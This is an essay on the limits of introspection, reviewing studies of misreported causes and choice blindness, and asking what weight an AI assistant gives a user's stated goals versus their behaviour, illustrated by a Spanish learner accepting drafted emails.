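# Limits of introspection and the weight an AI assistant should give to people's stated goals

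## Goals, reasons and causes: what people can report about themselves

Introspection is how people learn about their own current or very recent thoughts, feelings and wishes without having to observe themselves as an outsider would. Many philosophers have treated it as an especially secure source of knowledge. Experimental psychologists have been more skeptical, especially since the 1970s, when a series of studies showed people giving mistaken accounts of why they had chosen or judged as they did. Those studies now bear on the design of AI assistants, which are programs built on language models that write and carry out tasks at a user's request. An assistant has to work out what its user is trying to achieve, mainly from what she says she wants and what she does. One argument is that if people are poor judges of themselves, the assistant should rely on what they do.

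Whether that follows depends on what people judge poorly. For example, a woman who writes her work emails in Spanish with an assistant's help has told it that she wants to learn to write Spanish herself. The assistant offers a full draft of each email, and she accepts and sends eight out of ten. For the next email, it can write another draft, or it can supply a few verbs and leave the sentences to her. Her stated goal, meaning what she says she wants to achieve or want done, favors supplying the verbs, while her record of accepting drafts favors writing another one.

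An economist would describe that record as a revealed preference for finished drafts, meaning a preference inferred from what she chooses rather than what she says. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) defines revealed preferences as the tastes that would make sense of someone's observed actions, and distinguishes them from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. A preference for finished drafts would make sense of the eight acceptances, but concluding that finished drafts serve her interests is a further step.

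People's actions can also differ from their stated goals because of lying, lapses of will or mistaken beliefs. She may have announced the goal to please a teacher, or she may hold it but give in at five o'clock, or she may accept drafts because she thinks reading them is how one learns to write. The question here is only how far she could be sincerely wrong about what she wants.

### Four kinds of report

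She might tell the assistant any of the following:

- her goal: "I want to be able to write Spanish myself"
- a present feeling or evaluation: "I'm uneasy about sending a text I couldn't have written"
- the cause of a past choice: "I took yesterday's draft because I was short of time"
- a forecast of her behavior: "I'll write the next one on my own"

Her remark about yesterday's draft is a causal report, a person's account of what made her choose, judge or act as she did. Suppose the logs show that she accepts drafts just as often on empty afternoons as on crowded ones, and that she writes her own text whenever the program displays only an outline. Then the ready-made text on the screen, rather than lack of time, probably caused her choice. She could have made this mistake about the cause whether or not she wants to learn Spanish. Her forecast can also be wrong while she still wants to learn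 it. Or she may be right that she was short of time yesterday but wrong about her goal, because she is repeating an ambition that faded two years ago.

So an error in one kind of report does not entail an error in another. People who are wrong about causes may also tend to be wrong about goals, but it would take empirical evidence to show this.

There is some reason to expect the four reports to differ, because people do not arrive at them all in the same way. Introspective access is knowledge of one's own mental states or processes that does not rest on the evidence an outside observer would have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) counts a process as introspective only if it yields judgments solely about one's own mind, and about what is happening there now or was happening a moment ago. Forecasts do not qualify because they concern the future. A voter cannot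 introspect that she will be depressed if her candidate loses in November, though she may be able to introspect her attitude to the election today. The entry also raises the possibility that causes are not the sort of thing to which people have introspective access. The usual candidates for introspective access are conscious experiences and attitudes, which include desires and intentions.

That puts the learner's unease and her goal on the safer side, though not equally. The philosopher Quassim Cassam distinguishes trivial from substantial self-knowledge, and treats the difference as one of degree. *Affective Forecasting and Substantial Self-Knowledge* lists the marks of the substantial kind: it rests on evidence, it takes reflection, and other people may be better placed to judge. Knowing that she would like a coffee is near the trivial end. Knowing that she wants to learn a language seems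 to belong much further along, where honest mistakes are easier to make, because that aim has to last through months of irritation.

A characteristic error in people's reports about the causes of their own behavior or choices is to give a sincere but unfounded explanation, which psychologists call confabulation. The term comes from clinical work. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes a man with memory loss who believes he has been married for four months, though he has been married for thirty years. When asked how he could already have four children, he answers that he adopted them. He believes this, so he is not lying. On Bortolotti's account, a person confabulates about a choice when she does not know some of the key factors behind it but makes an ill-grounded claim about its causes anyway, even if that claim happens to be true.

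Bortolotti argues that people who confabulate about a choice still know what they chose and what their attitudes are, but lack information about how the choice or attitude came about. The knowledge they keep matters more for the assistant. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* (Kane, Smeekens and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction between *why* people feel or do something and *what* they feel or do, and reviews evidence that reports of the *what* can be accurate. In the studies it covers, researchers interrupt a task at unpredictable moments and ask people whether their minds were on it. Just before people report wandering thoughts, they make more errors and their response times vary more, and people cannot observe that variation in themselves. This is good support for reports of a momentary state, but it does not automatically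 extend to reports of a goal held over months, which are harder to make.

People can take a "why" question in different ways. Asked why she took the draft, the learner may name the consideration she acted on, such as the deadline, without knowing why deadlines matter so much to her. Sandis argues in *Verbal Reports and "Real" Reasons* that people are often right about the considerations they acted on but largely unaware of what led them to see these as reasons, and that much of the psychological literature conflates the two. The learner may also hear the question as a request to justify herself, and offer a good reason for taking drafts without meaning to describe what moved her. An assistant that treats either answer as a failed causal report will underestimate how well she knows herself.

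### The argument for discounting stated goals

The case for trusting behavior over words can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. People misreport the causes of their behavior.
2. Stated goals come from the same faculty as those misreports.
3. Behavior does not pass through that faculty.
4. So behavior deserves more weight than stated goals as evidence of what a person wants.

Experiments can test the first premise directly, because an experimenter who controls the cause of a choice knows what it is. She gives a piece of information to some participants but not others, measures how much it changes their judgments, and compares that effect with what the participants say influenced them. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson relied on this kind of evidence in their 1977 review, which did most to spread the idea that people cannot see their own mental processes. But such a study compares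 a causal report with a cause, so it can succeed completely without examining anyone's goals.

Extending the argument from causes to goals requires premise 2, the common faculty, which is the most disputed step. Evidence for it would show, by some measure other than people's own word, that they are wrong about their attitudes themselves, and preferably that the same people are wrong about both causes and attitudes. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks existing experiments show something close to this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his argument using the example of a shopper who explains her choice between pairs of stockings by saying "I thought this pair was softest", when she thought no such thing. She is wrong about the cause of her choice and also wrong that she made that judgment. *Self-knowledge (2004)*, a review article, likewise includes attitudes and personality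 among the things that involve mental processes inaccessible to consciousness.

There are two difficulties with stretching the experiments this far. First, the shopper produces her supposed judgment while explaining a choice she has already made, whereas the learner stated her goal before there was anything to explain. The worry is therefore weaker for her than if she had first mentioned learning Spanish as an excuse for two badly written emails. Second, according to the encyclopedia entry, philosophers do not generally accept any workable measure of attitudes as overriding people's own reports, and many of the experiments that discredit causal reports rely on self-report to find out what the participants' attitudes were. If such reports were worthless, those experiments' results would be worthless too. Nisbett and Wilson themselves grant that people know their "emotions, evaluations, and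 plans" better than observers do. People can still be wrong about their goals, but premise 2 needs evidence of its own.

Premise 3 looks the safest of the three, but it rules out only one source of error. Pressing "accept" is not a self-report, so the learner cannot misdescribe herself by doing it, though her idea of what she wants may well influence what she presses. Defaults can also influence people's choices. Beshears and colleagues discuss four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had enrolled six months after being hired, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them unless they opted out. It is hard to believe that half a workforce had changed its mind about saving. Many were probably putting off a decision or took the default for advice. The Spanish learner's full drafts also arrive by default,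 so her eight acceptances may partly reflect how the assistant presents its help.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish that behavior deserves more weight than what people say about their goals. Inferring goals from behavior avoids the errors of introspection, but it can go wrong in other ways. Behavior deserves more weight only if it is the more accurate guide, and the only way to establish that is to compare both against some standard of accuracy.

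### Three standards of accuracy

There are three standards for judging whether an assistant has the learner's goal right. Under the prediction standard, it is right if it can tell what she will choose next. Under the explanation standard, it is right if the goal explains the choices she has already made. Under the endorsement standard, it is right if its account of her goal matches what she would stand by after thinking it over with the relevant facts.

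Her past choices predict her next one better than her stated goal does. If her habits hold, a forecaster who always predicts "accept" will be right about eight times in ten, while one who relies on her stated goal and predicts that she will write the email herself will be right about twice. No experiment is needed to show this, because her past choices and her next choice are samples of the same behavior.

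The observer has a further advantage over the person's own account, at least when explanations are judged by how well they fit the record. The observer picks the goal that best fits her ten choices and then scores it on those same choices, so a goal taken from her own words can at most tie. But the best-fitting goal may not be the true cause. "She wants her emails done quickly" and "she takes whatever is on the screen" fit eight acceptances equally well, though they would call for quite different assistants.

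Past behavior loses some of its advantage as a predictor when circumstances change. If the assistant starts offering hints instead of drafts, she has no past choices involving hints, and what she says about wanting to learn may predict her behavior better. But as long as she faces the same screen and the same deadlines, the test almost guarantees that her past behavior will predict her choices better than her words do. Bortolotti objects to using prediction as a test of self-knowledge at all. A shopper who says she chose stockings for their texture, and next time passes over the softest pair, may simply have no settled criteria for choosing stockings.

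Endorsement on reflection does not favor the record in this way, because what people do under pressure can differ systematically from what they would stand by. Beshears and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a person gives full weight to whatever happens now and half weight to everything later. Suppose an effort costs 4 units and brings a benefit of 6 one period later. In advance, both count at half weight, and the effort is worth making (−½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1). When the moment arrives, the cost counts in full, and the effort is no longer worth making (−4 + ½ × 6 = −1). The learner would choose on Sunday to write Tuesday's email herself, but takes the draft when Tuesday comes. Both choices are behavior, and they reveal opposite preferences. The economists conclude that revealed preferences cannot be a reliable guide in such a case without a further assumption about which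 of them should count.

This standard is also biased, toward what people say. The obvious way to find out what someone endorses on reflection is to ask her, which makes her testimony both the evidence and the test. This is less circular than the behavioral standard, though, provided the reflection brings in something new. For example, someone can show the learner the eight drafts she accepted and ask again. She may say that she hadn't noticed and would like fewer of them, or that she now sees she mostly wants the emails sent. In the second case, her behavior has corrected her stated goal with her agreement.

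Judging which evidence is better therefore requires choosing a standard first. *Should I State or Should I Show? (2026)* found that people's choices guided an AI better than their written statements did, but it also notes that a person's true preferences may be unclear when stated and revealed preferences diverge. Anthropic has already chosen a standard for one kind of case, a person's reliance on the assistant. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic describes as the final authority on its vision for its Claude models, acceptable reliance is reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply supply it. The situation is different if the person has said she wants to improve her own abilities, as the Spanish learner has. Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really"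 wants, and tells it to ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous.

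## Experiments on misreported causes of behavior

The argument for discounting stated goals assumes that people misreport the causes of their behavior. The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which reviews earlier experiments and adds several small new ones.

### Stockings, detergents and a novel

In the most famous experiment, interviewers who said they were running a consumer survey asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. A similar survey found the same preference for the right-hand end among 378 people choosing from four different nightgowns.

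In another experiment, 81 students memorized a list of word pairs, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer later. For example, "ocean–moon" was meant to bring Tide to mind when the experimenters asked for the name of a detergent. All eight cues raised the share of people giving the target word, on average from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave a pair as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

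When the experimenters asked about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. But these answers did not match the real effects. For each of the eight words, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of people who reported an influence by the number the pairs had probably influenced. The ratios ranged from 0 to 244%, and across the words, reported influence was slightly negatively correlated with real influence.

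People also named causes that had no effect. In a third study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read it without a description of the baby's messy crib, some without a description of the baby, and some without either. The cuts changed the average emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. But 86% of those who had read about the crib said the description had increased the impact, and readers who had not seen it predicted it would have.

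The same psychologists showed students an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent, in a study they also published separately as *The Halo Effect* (1977). The teacher acted warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most students who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said that these had made them like him less. In fact, their dislike of him had made them find his accent irritating. I would say they misidentified the cause of their irritation, not the feeling itself, because they presumably were irritated.

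These studies don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose the situations largely because they expected participants to be wrong. They also admit that they were bad at choosing them. Most of the influences they expected to work had no effect, many they expected not to matter did, and their predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. This makes the results look less rigged, but experiments with stockings and word lists are still not a fair sample of the choices people have to explain.

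### Where the reports come from

People rarely say "I don't know" when asked why they did something. Nisbett and Wilson propose that they answer by judging which causes would be plausible, using theories they mostly share with the people around them. Some of these theories are explicit rules ("I stopped because the light changed"). Others are common assumptions about what pleases or annoys people, or patterns people have noticed in themselves. When people have no such theory, they look for a cause that resembles the effect.

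Someone might say he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. On this account, he asked himself why anyone enjoys parties, found a sensible answer, and quickly checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there. He did not observe the guests affecting his mood.

An experiment Norman Maier published in 1931 fits this account well. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even under persistent questioning. Before swinging the cord, Maier showed some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied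 that the swinging cord had helped. The twirled weight looks more like the solution, so it seems a more plausible cause.

The theory predicts that people will report the cause of a response correctly when it is easy to notice and plausible, and when there are few other plausible candidates. If a stranger walks up to someone, hits him and leaves, the victim can say correctly why he dislikes the stranger. People should do worse when the cause is the order or position of options, a background condition, or something that failed to happen, or when a small cause has a large effect. For example, insomniacs in one study blamed stress or chronic anxiety for their sleeplessness and overlooked overheated rooms and irregular hours.

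The Spanish learner said she took yesterday's draft because she was short of time. The theory predicts this kind of answer, because a deadline is a more obvious reason than ready-made text on the screen. She would tend to mention the deadline whether or not it affected her choice, so her explanation is about as accurate as a common-sense guess.

### Comparing people with observers

If people explain their own behavior with shared theories, outsiders who hold the same theories should explain it equally well. Researchers can test this with an observer comparison, which measures whether people explain their own choices better than outsiders do. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran such a comparison in 1977, and Nisbett and Wilson treat it as the strongest support for their account.

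Participants read a long file on a woman applying to work as a counselor at a crisis center. The experimenters varied five facts: whether she was physically attractive, whether she had an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated how likable, intelligent, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, and then said how much each fact had affected each rating. The experimenters measured the real effect of a fact as the difference in average ratings between participants who had received it and those who had not.

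Without seeing the file, the observers answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would influence their liking for her. The table shows the correlations of the participants' reports with the observers' predictions and with the real effects.

| Rating | Reports and observers' predictions | Reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
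| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |

Participants and observers were both very accurate about what had influenced the participants' ratings of intelligence, since everyone knows that good grades make a person seem intelligent. The observers' predictions correlated .98 with the real effects. For the other three ratings, both groups were equally inaccurate and made similar errors. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that accuracy alone is not evidence of introspection. A report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's report could be.

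Each correlation is based on only five pairs of averages, one pair for each fact, so the three low correlations with the real effects are very imprecise, and so is the .77. With five pairs, a correlation has to reach about .88 to pass the usual 5% significance test.

Agreement with observers is also hard to interpret. Adair and Spinner argue in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that it is a confounded test of whether people have access to their own processes. Two people may give the same right answer because both are guessing, or because one knows and the other guesses well, so the intelligence ratings are weak evidence of how participants reached their answers. The errors that participants and observers shared are better evidence, because it would be odd for both groups to err in the same direction if participants had been consulting something the observers lacked.

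Nisbett and Bellows's comparison concerned the causes of ratings. They did not run a similar test of people's knowledge of their *goals*, in which a researcher would show strangers the learner's ten choices, ask them what she was trying to achieve, and compare their answers and hers with some independent standard. An assistant would also be better informed than their observers were, because it has read the emails.

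### What the critics found wrong

Nisbett and Wilson say that people have access to mental contents but not to mental processes. In the most direct reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, Smith and Miller (1978) argue that this claim cannot be falsified and leaves "process" undefined. As MacCoun (1983) explains in *In Search of Introspection*, no result could contradict the claim if every accurate report is treated as a report of content and every inaccurate one as a failure to report process. Accurate reports can also be attributed to a shared theory that happened to be right.

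I think the observer comparison answers part of this. If people explained their own behavior more accurately than well-matched observers did, the strong version of the claim would be hard to defend, however one defined "process". Nisbett also gave a narrower formulation in a 1980 book with Lee Ross, which MacCoun quotes. The question there is whether a person is aware that particular responses depend on particular stimuli or features of the situation, and experiments can test this.

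Smith and Miller also object that Nisbett and Bellows compared average reports with average effects, which doesn't show whether each participant knew what had influenced her. Smith and Miller obtained the data and matched each participant's reports with her own ratings. They found small but significant correlations. Participants who called a fact influential tended to give above-average ratings on that item. This is limited evidence of self-knowledge in a study meant to show its absence.

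An effect on a group also need not have influenced every member. If the average figures applied to 100 people who memorized the ocean–moon pair, about 20 would name Tide, but about 10 of them would have done so without the pair. If all 20 said that the pair had nothing to do with it, about half would be right, and the experimenter could not tell which half. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that their participants may often have been correct that something else mattered more. Still, about 10 of the 20 would be wrong, and the reports did not rise and fall with the size of the real effect across the eight words.

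Several critics objected that each participant saw only one version of the materials. A student who has met only the cold teacher has nothing to compare him with, and even the researcher can find the effect only by comparing groups. Nisbett and Ross replied that in everyday life, too, we meet a warm instructor or a cold one, never the same man in both versions. They added that someone shown both versions can work out the influence by watching her own responses, as an outsider might. That second point is fair if the question is whether people introspect, but how a user arrived at an answer matters less when an assistant only needs the answer to be true.

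Participants may also have answered according to what they thought the experimenters expected or would think of them. Adair and Spinner argue that the data do not hold up under an analysis of these pressures. A reader asked how the passage about the crib affected her may assume that it did. A shopper may deny that position mattered because admitting it would sound foolish. Nisbett and Wilson concede both possibilities, but neither would easily explain why students volunteered their mothers' choice of detergent and left out the word pairs.

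### Was position really the cause?

Newell and Shanks (2014) later objected to the stockings study itself. *Unconscious influences on decision making* sets out four requirements for a test of awareness. The test should be reliable, meaning that irrelevant pressures such as the wish to look sensible do not affect it. It should be immediate, so that people have no time to forget, and sensitive, with good cues for recalling what they know. It should also be relevant, covering the information that drove the decision.

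Newell and Shanks argue that the stockings study fails on relevance. Shoppers generally examined the pairs from left to right. Suppose each shopper followed the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last one, prefer this one". With four identical pairs, the rule always leads her to the rightmost pair. Position then affects her choice only by setting the order in which she compares the pairs, and she acts on her judgments of quality. She would then be right to say that she chose on quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be strange to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person's choice.

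This is a good objection, but the rule is a hypothesis. Confirming it would require asking shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in sequence, and the experimenters in the 1977 study did not ask. If the hypothesis is right, the shoppers were still wrong that one pair was better than the others, but that is a mistake about stockings and not about their own minds. The study was also an unusually hard case for the shoppers because no pair was better than any other. Any shopper who cited the superior quality of her choice had to be wrong about the stockings, so her answer is little evidence of how well people report their reasons when they have good ones.

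The distinction also doesn't help with every experiment. The *Rabbit, Run* readers credited a passage with an effect it did not have, so they could not have been partly right about a hidden chain of causes. More broadly, Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that poor measures of awareness limit the evidence, but think Newell and Shanks understate how much evidence for unconscious influences remains. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, likewise welcome stricter tests but reject general skepticism about unconscious processes.

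The philosophical paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects to the usual reading of the stockings study. It argues that researchers have expected people to be able to introspect on the psychological *causes* of a decision process, when the proper target is the process itself. It also argues that they have confused introspecting on a decision with reasoning about it or remembering it afterwards. On this view, asking a shopper "why" a few seconds after she chooses does not test her introspection. Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged a similar limitation, writing that their studies could not show that people are *never* accurate and that a proper test might have to interrupt people in the middle of the process.

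These arguments support introspection in general more than they support the answers an assistant would receive, because an assistant usually asks after the event and may need to know about remote causes. The learner can truthfully report that she judged a draft good enough without knowing that she would have written her own email if the screen had been blank. To find that out, the assistant should show her a blank screen and observe what she does.

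### Repeat studies and a narrower claim

Direct replications of the 1977 experiments are scarce. FORRT's *Studies published in the 1970s*, part of a catalog of replication attempts, lists 64 studies, none of them Nisbett's. The closest repeat of the Nisbett and Bellows experiment is a French study, Beauvois and Cambon's *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity* (1997). The researchers gave 96 business students an applicant's file and varied three of the original five facts: her academic record, the spilled coffee and the car accident. They told half the students to form an overall impression of the applicant and the other half to remember as many details as they could.

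Among students forming an impression, reported and real effects correlated only .25, which is not significant with twelve pairs of values. This repeats the original result. The correlation was .97 among students memorizing details, but the two groups gave very similar reports (.85), so the memorizers had not become better at introspection. The groups differed in how they had judged the applicant. Beauvois and Cambon suggest that the memorizers formed few impressions while reading and later based their ratings on the same common theories they then cited as reasons. If so, people's explanations can become accurate because they decide in the way they say they do.

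Other researchers changed the design to answer the critics, and MacCoun reviews the early results. Peter White had each participant rate 32 fictitious people so he could measure the influences on each participant separately. Those who explained their ratings immediately were more accurate on three of five traits than those who explained them a week later, but the advantage disappeared when White averaged across participants. Wright and Rip asked 140 high school juniors and their parents to rank hypothetical colleges. Participants' accounts of their own rankings were significantly more accurate than their relatives' estimates. This was a harder test than the 1977 comparison with observers, because the relatives had done the same task and knew each other well.

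Not all the later results favored introspection. Weiss and Brown had women record their mood every day for two months, along with things that might affect it, such as the weather. The women's later estimates of what had mattered differed widely from what the records showed, and observers gave almost the same estimates as the women. Wilson, Laser and Stone found much the same in 1982. MacCoun saw no obvious reason why these results conflicted with those of White and of Wright and Rip. Perhaps a person ranking colleges deliberately weighs a few listed features, while a mood may have causes not on any such list. Consistent with this, Kellogg (1982) found in *When Can We Introspect Accurately About Mental Processes?* that people's introspective reports were accurate when a task led them to test hypotheses intentionally.

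In *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), Wilson narrowed the 1977 claim. He accepted that it was wrong about responses produced by conscious thinking, because people do have privileged access to the causes of those responses. He kept the claim for responses that come from unconscious processes. The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form, which is that people often misreport causes that are subtle or implausible, or that they never thought about when choosing.

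### Attitudes and motives

None of the experiments so far concerns goals, but part of the 1977 review comes closer because it covers attitudes and motives. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell published one of the studies it discusses in 1970. They measured people's attitude on a topic and, a week later, had them write an essay against their own view. People who believe they chose freely to write such an essay tend to move toward the position it defends, and these participants moved substantially. Bem and McConnell then asked them what their attitude had been a week earlier. A control group remembered accurately, but the essay writers said they had held their new view all along.

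Goethals and Reckman got a more dramatic result in a 1973 study of high school students' opinions on busing children to integrate schools. Each discussion group had three students who agreed with one another and a fourth whom the researchers had primed with arguments for the other side. Most students who had supported busing opposed it after the discussion. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and reminded them that their answers would be checked. On average, the former supporters recalled having been opponents. None of the students said that the discussion had changed their mind.

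Both studies found errors in people's reports of their past attitudes. Neither shows that people misreport their present attitudes, and both rely on reports of present attitudes to establish that there was any change. If the learner says that she has *always* wanted to write Spanish herself, an assistant should be more confident that she wants to now than that she always has. A dated note of what she said in January is better evidence of her aims then than her memory is. Her goal may also drift without her noticing. After two months of accepting drafts, she could sincerely say that she only ever wanted the emails sent. If Bem is right that people partly infer their attitudes from their own behavior, we should expect some drift of this kind.

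Experiments on cognitive dissonance and attribution pose the more serious challenge to stated goals. According to dissonance theory, people who do something unpleasant without a good reason will come to see it as less unpleasant. In one experiment, Zimbardo and colleagues asked participants to repeat a learning task that involved painful electric shocks. They gave some participants a good reason (the research was very important) and others a poor one (little more than idle curiosity). Those given the poor reason learned faster the second time and showed weaker bodily reactions to the shocks. The researchers concluded that these participants had come to find the shocks less painful, even though the participants did not report significantly less pain.

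In roughly two thirds of the experiments Nisbett and Wilson list, the manipulation changed behavior or bodily reactions but made no significant difference to what people said about their feelings or motives. Only two studies reported the correlation between verbal and behavioral measures of motive, and in both it was nil. Nisbett and Wilson wrote to the other investigators for the missing figures. Only three still had the data, and those correlations were also close to zero.

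Twenty pages later, the same paper concedes that people know their emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. This seems to conflict with the review, because if people's reports of pain and fear are unrelated to how they behave, it is unclear why their reports of plans should be trusted.

Part of the answer is that the concession is only comparative. Someone can know her own fear poorly and still know it better than a stranger does. Nisbett and Wilson also put "knowledge" in quotation marks and say that almost all psychologists and philosophers would call it superior, without vouching for its accuracy themselves.

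But I think the review supports less than it seems to. In the word-pair experiment, the experimenters controlled the cue, so they knew what had caused the extra answers. In the shock experiment, nobody had an independent measure of pain. The researchers inferred that it had fallen from the participants' faster learning and weaker reactions, and from dissonance theory, which predicted the fall. Perhaps the pain was unchanged, the participants reported it correctly, and the manipulation improved learning in some other way. Smith and Miller suspect that the 1977 argument serves partly to protect attribution theory from null results of this sort.

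Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the theories being tested could be wrong, but argue that *something* in the manipulation must have changed the behavior and that participants failed to mention it. This is a good defense of their claim about causes, but it doesn't establish that anyone misreported a motive. Showing that would require a measure of the motive that doesn't depend on the theory being tested.

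So the paper gives little direct reason to discount a stated goal, and it gives one reason to listen to it. Nisbett and Wilson note that a person may know whether she was pursuing a particular intention, and that an observer who doesn't know this may misjudge why she acted. Also, the pains and fears in their review were passing states that experimenters had tried to alter shortly before asking about them. The learner's case would be closer to those experiments if the assistant had just shown her ten polished drafts and then asked whether she still cared about learning. Her answer would still be evidence, but comparing it with an answer from before the drafts, or from a week without them, would help show whether the drafts had influenced it.

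## Experiments with swapped choices and with requests for reasons

Nisbett and Wilson could usually show that a group of people had misreported a cause, but not which members had done so. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden found a way to identify individuals who did. They asked a person to choose between two options, secretly gave her the one she had rejected, and asked why she had chosen it. If she named a feature that only the rejected option had, that feature could not have been her reason. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to report the swap.

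### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, ran the best-known version with 120 participants. A swap went like this:

1. The experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, with a copy of the other face hidden behind each.
2. The participant looked for two seconds, five seconds or as long as she liked, and pointed to the face she found more attractive.
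3. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the other card with his sleeve.
4. The participant picked up the card, which showed the face she had rejected, and explained why she had chosen it.

Each participant judged 15 pairs. The experimenter swapped three of them, and asked for reasons on those three and on three ordinary pairs.

Participants showed some sign of noticing 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. Unlimited time helped, but even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, participants caught at most 27% of swaps on the spot. Afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, described the trick, and let anyone who then claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped faces. Including these later reports, participants detected at most 26% of all swaps.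 Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a swap.

Some explanations could only have been about the wrong face, as when someone who had chosen a blonde said she liked the woman's dark hair. These explanations are confabulations, and we don't need to compare groups to show it. Other explanations could only have been about the original choice, as when a participant holding a picture of a solemn woman said she had chosen her because she smiled. So some people kept a trace of their original preference even while they accepted the wrong card. Many other answers were too general to assign to either face.

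The researchers expected explanations of swapped choices to be vaguer, less confident and less emotional than explanations of real ones, but independent raters found no difference. A year later, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of undetected swaps from a new group of participants. They used more than 30 measures, including counts of hedges, pauses, laughter, pronouns and tenses. When the experimenter had encouraged people to talk for a full minute, explanations of real choices contained slightly more nouns and slightly more positive adjectives. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and neither appeared in the 2005 data. The word counts were sensitive enough to find more than twenty differences between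 men's and women's explanations.

People may also make up their reasons for real choices. Johansson and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis still to be tested, and they are right to, because two accounts can sound alike but have different origins. For example, a witness who remembers a red car and a witness who is guessing may both say that the car was red. The word counts do imply, however, that an assistant cannot tell from the wording of a fluent, detailed explanation whether it is true.

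In a commentary published with the 2006 analysis, James Moore and Patrick Haggard doubted that the trick revealed much about ordinary choices. Few people care which of two strangers is more attractive, so they have little reason to defend their answer. Participants may also suspect a mix-up but not want to tell the experimenter. Later studies are relevant to both objections.

### Why detection rates differ

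Detection rates vary widely between studies, partly because researchers count different things. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) ran a computer version of the face task with 32 people in Singapore. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people used a ten-point scale to rate how sympathetic 20 women looked, and then had to explain some of their ratings. The computer displayed three of these ratings three points too high or too low. The same psychologists tested eyewitnesses in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (2018). Their 119 participants watched films of minor crimes, tried to pick each culprit out of a photo lineup, and returned two days later to justify their decisions as if in court. For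 two of the four culprits, the researchers presented a decision the participant had not made.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Detected at the time | Detected by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Chosen face, by a card trick | 13% of swaps | At most 26% of swaps |
| Taya and colleagues | Chosen face, on a screen | 17% of swaps | 81% of people, after a strong hint |
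| Sagana and colleagues | Rating of a face | 41% of changes | No usable figure |
| Sagana and colleagues | Lineup decision | 19% of changes | 61% of changes |

(The abstract of the ratings study mistakenly gives 41% as the share of changes that people missed.)

Participants in the lineup study caught 19% of the changes by one count and 61% by another. Most of the difference comes from changes they identified only after the researchers told them that some decisions might have been altered. Some of these late detections may be good guesses, as Taya and colleagues warn about their own figures. But the confidence ratings in the lineup study give reason to think that many participants who said nothing had registered a problem. Average confidence across all altered decisions fell from 69% to 44% when participants saw the altered version, compared with a fall from 71% to 66% for unaltered decisions.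 Participants objected in only 19% of the altered cases, so even a drop from 100% to zero in those cases would have lowered the average by 19 points. The rest of the 25-point fall must have come from cases in which participants said nothing.

How often people notice a swap also depends on the options. In a supermarket study, the Lund researchers secretly swapped jams and teas that shoppers had just chosen. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers caught no more than a fifth of the swaps at the time, and fewer than half by any measure. Children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of swaps, according to the review of earlier work in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). People also notice a change more often when it alters the kind of answer they gave. When eyewitnesses had said that the culprit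 was not in the lineup and researchers then told them they had identified someone, the odds that they would detect the change were 1.9 times as high as when researchers replaced one identified face with another. In an earlier field study, people missed 12–18% of the changes from "nobody" to "somebody" and 71–82% of the replacements.

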